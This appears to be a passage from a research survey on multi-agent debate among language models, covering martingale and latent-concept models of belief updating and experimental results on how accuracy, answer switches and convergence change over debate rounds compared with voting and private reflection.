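An agent's expected belief in the right answer can change between rounds if agents read only some of the others. In one of Choi and colleagues' examples, four agents sit in a ring, and each reads its own answer and those of its two neighbours. All start with a weight of 1 on the right answer and 1 on the wrong one, and only agent 1 answers correctly. After one update, agents 1, 2 and 4 have a belief of 0.4 in the right answer, while agent 3, which did not read agent 1's answer, has 0.2. In the next round, agent 3's belief is expected to rise as it reads its neighbours' answers, while the beliefs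 of agents 2 and 4 are expected to fall. These changes offset each other, so the expected average belief of the four agents stays at 0.35.

### Certainty without accuracy

A hypothetical group of three agents, each with weights of (3, 2), illustrates what the theorem allows. All three read every answer. In round 0, anywhere from zero to three agents can answer correctly, and each number of correct answers gives the agents a different belief for round 1.

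| Right answers in round 0 | Probability | New weights | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | (6, 2) | 0.750 |
| 2 | 43.2% | (5, 3) | 0.625 |
| 1 | 28.8% | (4, 4) | 0.500 |
| 0 | 6.4% | (3, 5) | 0.375 |

The average of the new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 0.6. A single debate can raise or lower the belief, but over many debates the gains and losses cancel.

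The total weight grows by three in every round, from 5 at the start to 14 by round 3. If the belief stays at 0.6, the standard deviation of the probabilities that an agent draws before answering falls from 0.20 to 0.13 over those rounds. The agents become more certain of their beliefs, but the beliefs are on average no more accurate.

This happens because the agents count copied opinions as new evidence. Adding up the answers would be correct if each were an independent observation of the world. In a same-model group, however, the round 0 answers are random draws from a belief that every agent already holds, so a correct update would leave each agent's weights at (3, 2). The agents in the model add the answers anyway, and in round 2 they also add the round 1 answers, which already depend on those from round 0.

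A lone agent that rereads its own answer makes the same mistake. From (3, 2) it moves to (4, 2) if it happened to answer correctly and to (3, 3) if it did not, so its expected belief is still 0.6. It becomes more certain because it has repeated itself, much as in degeneration of thought. Real self-reflection can change average accuracy, however, and a martingale cannot explain GPT-3.5's sharp drop on CommonSenseQA in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

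### Too little convergence

The model is less successful with the loss of diversity itself. If all agents have belief $p$, two of them disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 0.48 at the start of the example. Applying the counting rule round by round gives these averages over many debates:

| Round | Total weight | Expected belief | Pairwise disagreement | Chance that all three agree | Vote accuracy |
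|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.480 | 28.0% | 64.8% |
| 1 | 8 | 0.6 | 0.458 | 31.4% | 64.2% |
| 2 | 11 | 0.6 | 0.446 | 33.1% | 63.9% |
| 3 | 14 | 0.6 | 0.439 | 34.1% | 63.7% |
| Long run | no limit | 0.6 | 0.412 | 38.2% | 63.1% |

The vote gets slightly worse because the agents' answers become correlated. But even after endless debate, the three agents would be unanimous only 38% of the time. In experiments, agents converge far more, in one case reaching unanimity after twelve rounds. Smaller starting weights speed up convergence because the first answers then have more influence, but not by enough to match these results. With weights close to zero in the same 3 to 2 ratio, disagreement would still be 0.28 after three rounds and would never average less than about 0.26.

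*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, which builds on the same model, identifies some of its omissions. The counting rule ignores an agent's own reflection and the order in which it reads the answers. It also ignores the reasoning in those answers. The model further assumes that agents always answer at random in proportion to their beliefs, whereas a real agent that reads two answers of A and one of B may simply choose A. If all three agents chose the majority answer in round 1, each would be right 64.8% of the time instead of 60%, and disagreement would disappear immediately. Individual accuracy would then not be a martingale, but debate would still not improve the accuracy of the vote, which would stay at 64.8%.

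Flat accuracy on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence for the counting rule. Suppose each agent has a 60% chance of answering correctly on half of a test's questions and a 40% chance on the other half. If all agents adopt the majority answer, accuracy rises to 64.8% on the first half and falls to 35.2% on the second. The average stays at 50%, even though debate changed the accuracy on every question and made the group unanimous.

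Choi and colleagues found that average individual accuracy stayed roughly flat over the rounds on most of their benchmarks. They also ran a more direct test, in which each agent read only some of the others' answers to formal logic questions. They compared accuracy in one round with average accuracy over five reruns of the next round. Across six comparisons, the change ranged from a fall of 0.5 percentage points to a rise of 2.3. These results support the prediction that debate has little effect on average accuracy, but they do not show that agents count answers.

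### Latent concepts and echo chambers

A year earlier, in 2024, Estornell and Liu's *Multi-LLM Debate* proposed a model with stronger convergence. In this model, an agent infers a latent concept, or underlying idea of what the question is about, and writes a response that fits it, rather than choosing directly between answers. In the rolling-circle problem, one concept is a circle on a straight track, which leads to the answer three. Another is a circle whose centre travels around a second circle, which leads to four.

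Their main assumption is that the question and the other agents' responses affect a new response only through the concept that the agent infers. Given the concept, it makes no difference what the agent has read. From this they derive the probability that agent $i$ writes response $z_i^{(t+1)}$ after reading the question $x$ and the $n$ responses $Z^{(t)}$ from the previous round:

$$P\left(z_i^{(t+1)}\mid Z^{(t)},x\right)\propto\sum_{\theta}P\left(z_i^{(t+1)}\mid\theta\right)P(x\mid\theta)P(\theta)\prod_{j=1}^{n}P\left(z_j^{(t)}\mid\theta\right)$$

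The sum runs over the possible concepts $\theta$, and every probability also depends on the agent's own model. If the agent answered alone, it would use only the factors before the product. The product represents the influence of the other responses. Because it multiplies probabilities, whereas Choi's rule adds counts, a few similar responses can outweigh the rest.

Suppose that, from the question alone, an agent gives the right concept a probability of 5/8, or odds of 5 to 3. Suppose also that an agent with either concept writes the matching answer 90% of the time. In round 0, each agent is then right 60% of the time ($0.9\times 5/8+0.1\times 3/8$). Every response it reads multiplies the odds by 9 in favour of the concept that the response fits. After one right and two wrong responses, the odds are

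$$\frac{5}{3}\times 9\times\frac{1}{9}\times\frac{1}{9}=\frac{5}{27}$$

and the agent gives the right concept a probability of only 16%. Under the counting rule, the same three answers would leave an agent with weights of (3, 2) undecided at 50%.

Three such agents converge much faster than the counting agents. (The numbers are invented, and other values would change the speed.)

| Round | Disagreement, counting answers | Disagreement, inferring concepts | Individual accuracy, inferring concepts | Vote accuracy, inferring concepts |
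|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 60.0% | 64.8% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 63.3% | 65.5% |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 63.3% | 65.5% |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 63.1% | 65.3% |

Disagreement falls by almost half in the first round, and the chance of unanimity rises from 28% to 61%. Individual agents become almost as accurate as the majority vote, whose accuracy barely changes. Some disagreement remains, partly because an agent's answer fails to match its concept 10% of the time, which would produce disagreement of 0.18 even if all three agents had the same concept. Agents that read the same mixed responses can also infer different concepts.

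Estornell and Liu prove two results about large groups. First, if all agents are copies of one model, the probability that a round changes the most likely concept approaches zero as the number of agents grows. They call this an echo chamber. Second, in any group, as more responses share the same most likely concept, that concept alone comes to determine what an agent writes next, and the dissenting responses and the question lose their influence. Neither result implies that the winning concept is wrong. Both describe the limit as the group grows, so they don't give the number of rounds that three or five agents would need to settle on a concept.

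In Estornell and Liu's model, errors come from misconceptions. An agent has a misconception about a true concept if it judges that some false concept better explains more than half of the questions the true concept generates. For example, an agent would have a misconception if it treated most problems about circles rolling on circles as if the track were straight. Estornell and Liu prove that the group's expected accuracy after the final round falls as more agents share a misconception. They add that using more models is unlikely to help, because models with similar training data tend to have similar misconceptions.

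This is also a problem for voting. If the agents in the example began with odds of 3 to 5 against the right concept, each agent would be right 40% of the time and the round 0 vote would be right 35.2% of the time. One round of debate would lower individual accuracy to 36.7% and the vote's accuracy to 34.5%. The shared mistake causes most of the damage to the vote. Debate adds a little more and removes much of the disagreement that might have warned a user.

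In both models, agents converge without any incentive to do so. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) add an incentive in a game-theoretic model, presented in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* Two debaters choose their messages, and a judge then decides between two answers. If the debaters are rewarded only for agreement, they drop messages on which they differ. Chen and colleagues prove that an ideal judge who sees only the remaining messages can do no better than one who sees them all, and does worse if the dropped messages would sometimes have changed the verdict.

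Chen and colleagues also rank debates that seek agreement above competitive ones, in which each debater tries to win over the judge. This ranking is less convincing because they assess competitive debates by their worst stable outcome and agreement-seeking debates by their best. In the worst competitive outcome, the judge learns nothing about the answer from the debaters' messages. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that competitive debates can also have informative outcomes.

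### When debate can beat a vote

The theory doesn't rule out a gain from debate, since the vote in the concept example rose from 64.8% to 65.5% after one round. Hu and colleagues (2025) present a theorem that debate can outperform a majority vote on the first answers. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) restate this theorem and try to reconcile it with the martingale.

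Hu and colleagues' model also uses latent concepts, and what an agent has read again affects its response only through the concept. The model adds the assumption that at least one agent's round 0 response fits the true concept better than any false one (a "correct seed"). One theorem is that expected accuracy in the next round is higher if the current responses include one that strongly fits the true concept. Another is that, under further regularity conditions, the result of the debate is more likely to be right than the round 0 vote.

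The first theorem is consistent with the martingale because it compares two sets of responses, not two successive rounds. The three counting agents satisfy the same inequality. Their belief in round 1 is 0.5 if one of their round 0 answers is right and 0.375 if none is. The right answer makes their belief higher, but both values are below the 0.6 they started with.

Selecting only debates with a correct seed, meaning that at least one of the three agents is right, can also make a neutral process look like an improving one. In these debates, which are 93.6% of the total, the average belief rises from 0.6 to 0.615 in round 1 because the selection has removed the cases in which all three agents were wrong. The vote's accuracy still falls, from 69.2% in round 0 to 66.4% in round 1, so a correct seed alone is not enough for debate to beat a vote.

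Yoa and colleagues distinguish a neutral regime, in which all agents have equal influence and similar beliefs, from a corrective regime, in which some responses carry a stronger signal of the truth. Their simplest case of the corrective regime is a debate that contains a correct seed. But wrong responses can seed false concepts in the same way, so a correct seed leads to correction only if it is also more persuasive than the wrong responses.

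Concepts allow for this, because a response can contain evidence as well as an answer. Suppose one agent in the rolling-circle example gives a derivation that is 200 times as likely to come from someone with the right concept. The other two give ordinary wrong responses, each nine times as likely under the false concept. The odds become

$$\frac{5}{3}\times\frac{200}{9\times 9}\approx 4.1$$

and a reader now gives the right concept a probability of about 80%, although two of the three responses are wrong. A vote would have returned the wrong answer. This is the best theoretical case for debate: the agents can recognise a good argument even when most of them could not have produced it. It is more plausible for a proof that a reader can check than for a fact that a reader either remembers or does not.

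The comparison should also account for the number of responses, because beating the round 0 vote is easier than beating a vote with as many responses as the debate used. In the concept example, debate reaches 65.5% after one round using six responses, three from each round. A vote on six independent answers, with ties settled by chance, would be right 68.3% of the time.

Yoa and colleagues suggest holding a debate only if a leading agent is unsure of its answer. They prove that accuracy is then higher than the leader's own by at least

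$$P(\text{unsure})\times\rho\times\delta$$

where $\rho$ is here the chance that a consulted agent supplies a correct seed and $\delta$ is the gain from reading one. If the leader is unsure about 40% of questions and the other values are 0.5 and 0.2, the gain is four percentage points. However, the proof assumes both that $\delta$ is positive and that the leader loses nothing when no seed appears. It also compares debate with a single agent, not with a vote.

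### What produces upward drift

A group of counting agents improves on average only if right answers have more influence than wrong ones. Different starting beliefs do not guarantee this. Choi and colleagues show that in a mixed group, the agents' pooled belief is still a martingale if all agents have the same total weight and read every answer.

When agents have unequal weights, the group's expected average belief in the right answer rises if the more accurate agent has more weight, because that agent moves less, and falls if it has less weight. Suppose one agent has weights of (8, 2) and another (1, 1), so that their average belief in the right answer is 0.65. After they read each other's answers, the expected average is 0.675. If the more accurate agent instead has weights of (1.6, 0.4) and the other (5, 5), the average again starts at 0.65, but the expected average falls to 0.625.

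*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* derives a similar condition for debates in which agents state their confidence. Each agent gives a confidence score with its answer, and the others add that score, instead of 1, to their weight for that answer. The expected belief in the right answer then rises if confidence tracks correctness, meaning that right answers' share of the total expected confidence is never below the agents' chance of being right and is sometimes above it.

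In the earlier example of three agents with weights of (3, 2), suppose right answers have a confidence of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.6. Right answers then make up 60% of the answers but receive 69% of the expected confidence, so the expected belief rises from 0.6 to 0.627 in one round. If the two scores are swapped, it falls to 0.573. If every answer has a confidence of 0.9, it stays at 0.6. Uniformly high confidence therefore has no effect on the expected belief, while higher confidence in wrong answers lowers it by about as much as higher confidence in right answers raises it.

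*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* treats greater variety in the first answers as a way to improve the starting point of a debate, with no effect on the drift afterwards. The argument assumes that starting with more distinct answers never makes a debate less likely to succeed. This is doubtful for agents that only count how many times each answer appears. If six of ten candidate answers are right and the other four are all wrong in different ways, choosing five distinct answers leaves one right answer and four wrong ones. The selection guarantees that the debate starts with a right answer, but it reduces the share of right answers from 60% to 20%. It helps only if the agents can tell which answer is better.

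Liu and colleagues put that ability into the model directly. After reading the others, each agent also makes a private critique, which adds weight to the answers it finds convincing. Let $m$ be the total weight of the critique and $\mathbb{E}[\beta]$ the weight that it is expected to give to the right answer. Its advantage is

$$\delta=\mathbb{E}[\beta]-mp$$

so the critique helps only if it favours the right answer more strongly than the agent's existing belief $p$ does. Under the martingale's condition, and with each answer read still adding one, the expected change in belief is

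$$\frac{\delta}{S+m+n}$$

If $\delta$ is zero, this is the original martingale. A negative $\delta$ makes the belief fall.

Suppose the three agents' critiques have a total weight of 1, with 0.8 of it always on the right answer. The expected belief then rises from 0.600 to 0.622, 0.636 and 0.646 over three rounds, and a vote in round 3 would be right about 70% of the time. After ten rounds the belief would be only 0.677. Progress slows because the total weight keeps growing, so each critique counts for less, and because the advantage of the critique shrinks as the belief approaches 0.8. Liu and colleagues prove that even a constant advantage guarantees a gain that grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

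Liu and colleagues combine this with the effective number of voters to explain why accuracy might rise early in a debate and fall later. At first, critique improves the individual answers while they are still fairly independent. Later, the agents have all read much the same material, so their answers become more correlated and combining them by vote improves accuracy less. The two parts of the explanation come from separate results, and Liu and colleagues do not derive the round in which accuracy should peak.

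## Accuracy measured round by round

In the earliest measurements, accuracy rose for several rounds of debate, but in most later ones it stayed level or fell after the first or second round.

### The gains of 2023

Du and colleagues tested their protocol on arithmetic with six numbers, such as 12 + 15 × 21 + 0 − 3 × 27. The accuracy of three copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo rose with each round up to about the fourth, then levelled off. If the paper's chart counts the independent answers as round 1, as its illustrations do, the fourth round was the third revision. Du and colleagues also noticed that in long debates the models attended mostly to the latest messages, which may be why further rounds didn't improve accuracy.

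Their main comparison used three agents and two rounds:

| Method | Arithmetic | GSM8K | Chess moves (engine score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 67.0% | 77.0% | 91.4 |
| One agent with reflection | 72.1% | 75.0% | 102.1 |
| Majority vote | 69.0% | 81.0% | 102.2 |
| Debate | 81.8% | 85.0% | 122.9 |

Each mathematics column is based on 100 questions. Debate's lead of 12.8 points over the vote in arithmetic is about two and a half standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Its lead of four points on GSM8K is less than one standard error, and it disappeared in Huang and colleagues' larger test once the vote used as many responses as the debate. Du and colleagues also report 71.1% for debate on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, against 63.9% for a single agent. They left out the vote there because answers to factual tasks are hard to compare.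 That is true of the biographies they also tested, but MMLU answers are letters from A to D, which are easy to count. Without a vote for comparison, the MMLU result doesn't show what debate adds to one.

They also compared a short prompt, which asked agents for an updated answer "based off the opinion of other agents", with a longer one that described those opinions as "additional advice". Agents given the longer prompt kept their own answers for longer and agreed more slowly, but their final answers were more accurate. The paper that made debate popular therefore contains evidence that fast agreement can reduce accuracy.

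A debate can also produce a right answer that no agent had at the start. In one problem, Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB per minute. After 40% of the download, her computer restarts, which takes 20 minutes, and she has to begin again. The download takes 40 + 20 + 100 = 160 minutes in total. In round 0, ChatGPT answered 120 and Google's Bard answered 100. After reading Bard's answer, ChatGPT reworked the problem and got 160. No vote on the first answers, weighted or not, could have produced 160. On a set of 20 problems, ChatGPT alone solved 14, Bard alone solved 11, and the two in debate solved 17.

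### Five agents on seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues ran debates of up to five rounds with five copies of a small open model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B. They used seven sets of 100 to 300 questions: arithmetic, GSM8K, professional medicine, formal logic, everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA), choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage (HellaSwag), and choosing the more helpful or harmless of two texts. These are the average scores when every agent reads every other:

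| Model | One agent | Vote in round 0 | Vote after round 2 | After round 3 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 71.1% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.9% | 67.6% |

Both models lost accuracy as the debate went on, and by round 5 the Qwen group scored lower than a single Qwen agent. Accuracy declined in the same way when each agent read only some of the others' responses. With a central agent that combined all the responses, Qwen's average was between 65.5% and 66.7%.

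However, most of Qwen's gap between voting and debate comes from a single test set of 100 arithmetic questions, on which the vote scored 99% and the debates 76%, 67% and 67%. Averaged over the other six sets, the vote scored 73.2% and the debates 73.4%, 71.8% and 71.1%. On the five multiple-choice sets, two rounds of debate beat the vote on four, by at most 2.7 points, and tied on the other. For Llama, the vote stays about 2.5 points ahead without arithmetic. Voting probably does so well in arithmetic because wrong answers can be any number and rarely match, so two right answers out of five often win. Wrong answers match more often when there are only a few options.

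The later decline remains when arithmetic is excluded, and the results for the two mathematics sets partly show how it happens. Choi and colleagues also report the average accuracy of the individual agents, which the next table compares with the accuracy of their vote. The round 0 averages are the single-agent scores.

| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K, average agent | GSM8K, vote | Arithmetic, average agent | Arithmetic, vote |
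|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 0 | 87.1% | 94.0% | 81.4% | 99.0% |
| Round 2 | 72.7% | 88.7% | 48.8% | 76.0% |
| Round 3 | 72.4% | 85.3% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Round 5 | 72.9% | 83.3% | 49.4% | 67.0% |

From round 2 to round 5, the average agent's accuracy hardly changed, but the vote's accuracy fell by 5.4 points on GSM8K and nine points in arithmetic. Either the correct answers must have been concentrated on fewer questions, or agents must have given the same wrong answer more often. In both cases the agents became more alike, which weakens a vote just as copying does. This is an inference from the two sets of scores, because Choi and colleagues don't report how varied the answers were in each round.

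The flat averages that Choi and colleagues offer in support of the martingale theorem begin only at round 1. By then, the table shows, the average Qwen agent had already dropped from 87.1% to 77.4% on GSM8K and from 81.4% to 54.0% in arithmetic. A martingale predicts no such drop. Some of it may be due to the 512-token limit on responses, since an agent that discusses four other solutions may run out of space before it states its own answer. Consistent with this, the votes stayed far more accurate than the average agent. A shared wrong answer would have won more of the votes, so many of the failed answers must have been scattered or missing.

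How a program finds the answer in an agent's text can even decide which method wins. Choi and colleagues told each agent to end with its answer in a fixed format. They also scored GSM8K with the rules that Du and colleagues had used:

| Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K | Fixed answer format | Du's scoring rules |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 87.1% | 66.2% |
| Vote in round 0 | 94.0% | 67.0% |
| Debate, two rounds | 88.7% | 75.3% |

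Debate scores 5.3 points below the vote with the fixed format but 8.3 points above it with the older rules, plausibly because the older rules missed many correct answers in round 0 and each revision gave agents another chance to write their answers in a form the program could read. This may explain some of the 2023 gains, although GPT-3.5 may have formatted its answers differently from Qwen.

### What an unchanged score can hide

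Accuracy can stay flat from round to round because harmful and helpful switches cancel out, so Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) count them separately in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*. In one example, three copies of GLM-4.6, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, debate 200 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

| | Right majority after round 3 | Wrong majority after round 3 | Total |
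|---|---|---|---|
| Right majority in round 0 | 146 | 6 | 152 |
| Wrong majority in round 0 | 5 | 43 | 48 |
| Total | 151 | 49 | 200 |

Accuracy fell from 76.0% to 75.5%, a net loss of one question. But the debate changed the outcome on 11 questions, as six correct answers became wrong and five wrong ones were corrected.

The six harmful switches came from 152 right majorities, a rate of 3.9%, and the five helpful ones from 48 wrong majorities, a rate of 10.4%. A wrong majority was therefore more than twice as likely to switch to the right answer as a right majority was to switch to a wrong one. Accuracy still fell, because the group had so many more right majorities to lose. If $a$ is the accuracy of the round 0 vote, $h$ the harmful rate and $k$ the helpful rate, accuracy changes by

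$$(1-a)k-ah$$

With GLM-4.6's rates, debate would leave accuracy unchanged on a test where the first vote was right 72.5% of the time, and would raise it by 3.2 points on a test where the first vote was right half the time. Real rates will differ from test to test, but the calculation shows that debate can look useless on an easy benchmark and useful on a hard one even if the agents judge each other's arguments equally well on both.

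The number of revisions is even less informative than the score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B changed their answers during debates at nearly the same rate, but Llama lost 8.5% of its correct majorities and Sonnet lost 2.2%.

### Switches in 6,925 debates

Li and colleagues' main data on timing come from 6,925 debates on MMLU-Pro, each between three copies of one model, with three rounds of revision. The prompt told each agent to defend its position unless it found a genuine logical error in its own reasoning, which resembles the wording that made Du's agents more stubborn. The round 3 scores below follow from the round 0 scores and the answer switches.

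| Model | Debates | Vote in round 0 | Vote after round 3 | Harmful switches | Helpful switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,003 | 50.7% | 51.3% | 86 | 98 |
| Phi-4-mini | 2,161 | 50.6% | 53.5% | 112 | 174 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2,161 | 45.3% | 64.3% | 50 | 461 |
| Qwen3-8B | 200 | 28.0% | 62.0% | 3 | 71 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 200 | 71.5% | 76.0% | 1 | 10 |
| Gemini 3-flash | 200 | 85.0% | 85.5% | 1 | 2 |

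All six groups gained from debate, by between half a point and 34 points. Llama's score rose by only 0.6 points, but that gain came from 184 switches, far more than Gemini's.

Li and colleagues date a harmful switch to the round in which a right majority first becomes wrong. Most of the 253 harmful switches (149, or 58.9%) began in round 1, when the agents first read each other. Another 47 began in round 2 and 57 in round 3, so a group that has kept the right answer for two rounds can still lose it in the third.

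Li and colleagues averaged the rate of harmful switches within each model family, using 14 models in total. The rate was 0% for DeepSeek, 0.3% for Google, 1.5% for OpenAI, 2.2% for Anthropic, 8.5% for Meta, 10.2% for Microsoft's Phi and 25.1% for Qwen. Several of these figures come from a single model. Anthropic's, for example, comes from Sonnet 4.5, which made two harmful switches among 93 right majorities. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not part of this comparison, lost 11.2% of its right majorities, so commercial models do not always have low rates.

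Qwen's 25.1% is largely an artefact. Four of its six models ran with long reasoning turned on, apparently with a limit of 1,024 tokens per response. Most of their responses ended before stating a final answer, so the scoring program used other rules and, as a last resort, took the last option letter in the text. These four models appeared to lose between 22.1% and 47.6% of their right majorities. When Li and colleagues reran them with long reasoning turned off, the rates were between 2.4% and 6.5%. With the new figures, the family's average is about 4.1%, below Meta's and Phi's.

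The rates also depend on the questions. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost no right majority on MMLU-Pro, but it lost 10 of 111 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Mistral Small 4 lost 20 of 120 on GPQA but made 21 helpful switches, so its accuracy changed by only half a percentage point.

### What happens if the first majority stands

Li and colleagues replayed the 6,525 debates of the four smaller models in the table above, but kept the majority answer from round 0, which amounts to a vote without debate. This rule prevented all 251 harmful switches but also cancelled 804 helpful ones, so accuracy was 8.5 percentage points lower than with debate. The rule would be worth adopting only for someone who considers a harmful switch at least 3.2 times as bad as a missed correction.

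In these data, a group of copies of the same model was more accurate after debating than a vote on its first answers, by a margin far too large to be due to chance. This counts against any general claim that debate adds no accuracy.

Li and colleagues also tried to stop only the debates most at risk of a harmful switch. Before the debates, they presented each model with weak and strong counterarguments to its answers, half of them with a claim that other experts agreed. They estimated the risk from how often the model gave way. A rule kept the first majority answer whenever the risk exceeded a threshold, which they chose on three models and tested on the fourth. Each time, the threshold that worked best on the three models was higher than any risk score, so the rule never intervened. A cruder rule, which intervened whenever a model had given way to at least 70% of the counterarguments, prevented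 97 harmful switches but also blocked 280 helpful ones.

Another rule waits until round 1 and restores the first majority if the agents have abandoned it. On a separate set of 1,255 debates, it reversed 74 harmful switches and 56 helpful ones. But every harmful switch in that set came from the four Qwen models with the cut-off responses. After the rerun, the rule reversed 16 harmful switches and 17 helpful ones. A change of majority in round 1 is important, but it can be a correction as easily as a mistake.

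### How far the 8.5 points can be trusted

Debate added a net 553 correct answers, 479 of them from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Llama and Phi together gained the other 74 over 4,164 debates, an increase of 1.8 percentage points.

Qwen3-8B's first vote was right on only 28.0% of its questions, although a single copy of the same model got 59.8% right in separate runs on 188 MMLU-Pro questions. The questions and settings may have differed, but some round 0 answers in the debates may also have been incomplete, with later rounds supplying what was missing. This is clearer on GPQA, where DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from 56.1% to 74.7%, apparently through 47 helpful switches. The program found no majority in round 0 in 40 of that model's 198 debates. Li and colleagues count a question without a valid first majority as initially wrong, so some of the 47 switches may be first answers that arrived late.

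Ties cause a related problem. If three agents give three different answers, the program picks the one that comes first alphabetically. If that answer is wrong, the table records a wrong majority, even though there was no majority and another agent may have been right. In the part of the data that Li and colleagues checked, about one in ten recorded majorities came from a tie.

In later experiments they counted ties as undecided, and the results show how much this can matter. They ran debates with open reasoning models on MMLU-Pro and on the hardest level of the MATH competition problems. In all 11 combinations of model and test, accuracy after round 3 was at least as high as in round 0, and the largest gain was 5.4 points. One of the models, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, made 72 harmful switches and 22 helpful ones on MATH, which alone would have lowered its accuracy by 3.8 points. Instead, accuracy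 rose from 78.3% to 81.4%, because the group started with 207 undecided questions and settled many of them correctly. Turning a three-way split into a right answer helps the user, but it is different from persuading a wrong majority. Switches between right and wrong majorities also explain only about one of the 5.4 points that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gained on MATH at its low reasoning setting.

The rerun of the Qwen models suggests that the gain can also vanish. Once those models gave complete answers, the set of about 1,250 debates that includes them had 23 helpful switches and 22 harmful ones, so debate added one right answer overall.

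The replay also compares a vote on three responses with a debate that uses twelve, so it does not repeat Huang and colleagues' test with equal numbers of responses, in which voting beat debate. It also cannot show that the other agents' messages caused the gain, because agents that revised in private would have had three more attempts too. Li and colleagues separately compared debate with private revision.

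### Why the two sets of results differ

Choi and colleagues found that debate usually lowers the accuracy of the vote, while Li and colleagues found that it usually raises it. Differences in initial accuracy explain some of this disagreement. In Li's replay, the first vote was right in 48.2% of debates, which left many wrong majorities to correct. Debate turned 8.0% of the right majorities wrong and 23.8% of the wrong ones right. At those rates, debate would leave accuracy unchanged if the first vote were right about 75% of the time. Choi's Qwen agents began at 76.9%, so debate would not have raised their accuracy even at the rates Li's models achieved.

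Choi and colleagues also used five agents instead of three. A vote among five is more accurate and leaves fewer ties for a debate to settle. The prompts also differed. Choi and colleagues asked agents to use the other opinions as advice in revising their own, but did not tell them to defend an answer in which they found no error. Two of Choi's seven test sets have free-form numerical answers, where voting does particularly well, while all of Li's main data are multiple-choice. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time across both designs, so how much each contributes is unknown.

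*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* found that accuracy can fall over the rounds when models of different strength debate, even if the stronger ones are in the majority. A group that starts with high average accuracy can therefore still get worse as models switch from correct to incorrect answers.

### Gains after the first round

In the debates between copies of GPT-5.4-mini, nine of the ten helpful switches came in round 1. The tenth and the only harmful switch came later and cancelled out, so the group had made its whole gain of 4.5 points after one revision. The share of debates in which all agents agreed rose from 90.0% to 93.5% over the three rounds, so the last two rounds brought more agreement but no net gain in accuracy.

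Choi and colleagues' results for three copies of GPT-4 show much the same pattern:

| Test | Vote in round 0 | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 99.7% | 98.7% | 98.7% | 98.3% |
| CommonSenseQA | 87.2% | 87.9% | 87.8% | 87.8% |
| HellaSwag | 90.8% | 90.8% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Choosing the better of two texts | 56.1% | 55.8% | 55.8% | 54.6% |

The differences are small, but no later round beat round 1 on any of the four tests. Round 1 beat the vote only on CommonSenseQA. More rounds didn't help the larger Qwen2.5-32B on GSM8K either. It scored 94.0% after two rounds and 93.7% after three and five, compared with 94.3% for the vote. *Voting or Consensus?* likewise reports that more rounds of discussion before a vote lowered performance.

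Arithmetic is a partial exception. Du's agents kept improving for several rounds. Choi's Llama group rose from 82% after round 2 to 83% after round 3 and 85% after round 5, a gain of only three questions out of 100, though the vote in round 0 had scored 89%. An agent can check a calculation step by step, so another round may help with arithmetic when it wouldn't help with a medical question.

If helpful switches generally come as early as they did for GPT-5.4-mini, stopping after round 1 would keep most of the benefit of debate. It would also avoid many of the 104 harmful switches in Li's data that began in round 2 or 3. The replays don't test this, because they restore the majority from round 0. A replay that kept the majority from round 1 would directly measure how the later rounds affect accuracy.

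## Experiments that remove the other agents' messages

An agent in a debate sees the other agents' opinions, but it also gets another turn at the question, more text in which to reason, and another chance to state its answer in a form the scoring program can read. Comparing its first and last answers measures all of these effects together. A matched control isolates the effect of the messages by having the same agents answer the same questions over the same number of rounds, without the other agents' messages in their prompts.

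The control can change the conclusion. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, a single copy of Qwen2.5-7B solved 25.6% of the problems in GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with much larger numbers. Ten copies that debated for two rounds solved 58.8%, but ten copies that revised in private solved 61.0%, so the improvement did not require debate.

### Ten agents, with and without messages

Bertalanič and Fortuna tested groups of ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B. Besides GSM-Hard, they used MMLU-Hard, a selection of multiple-choice questions from five difficult MMLU subjects, including college physics and formal logic. After round 0, each group revised its answers twice. In debate, an agent read the other nine agents' answers, their stated confidence and a shortened version of their reasoning. In reflection, it read only its own previous answer. In a third condition, reasoning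 about unrelated problems replaced the other agents' messages in the prompt, to test whether a longer prompt alone changes the results.

| Test and model | One agent | Debate | Reflection | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
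| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

Reflection beat debate in all six comparisons, but the evidence for some of them is weak. The strongest evidence comes from Qwen on GSM-Hard, with three runs on 1,017 questions. Reflection was right and debate wrong in 5.6% of those cases, and the reverse was true in 3.4%. The other five comparisons each used three runs of 100 questions, and Llama's two gaps could easily be due to chance.

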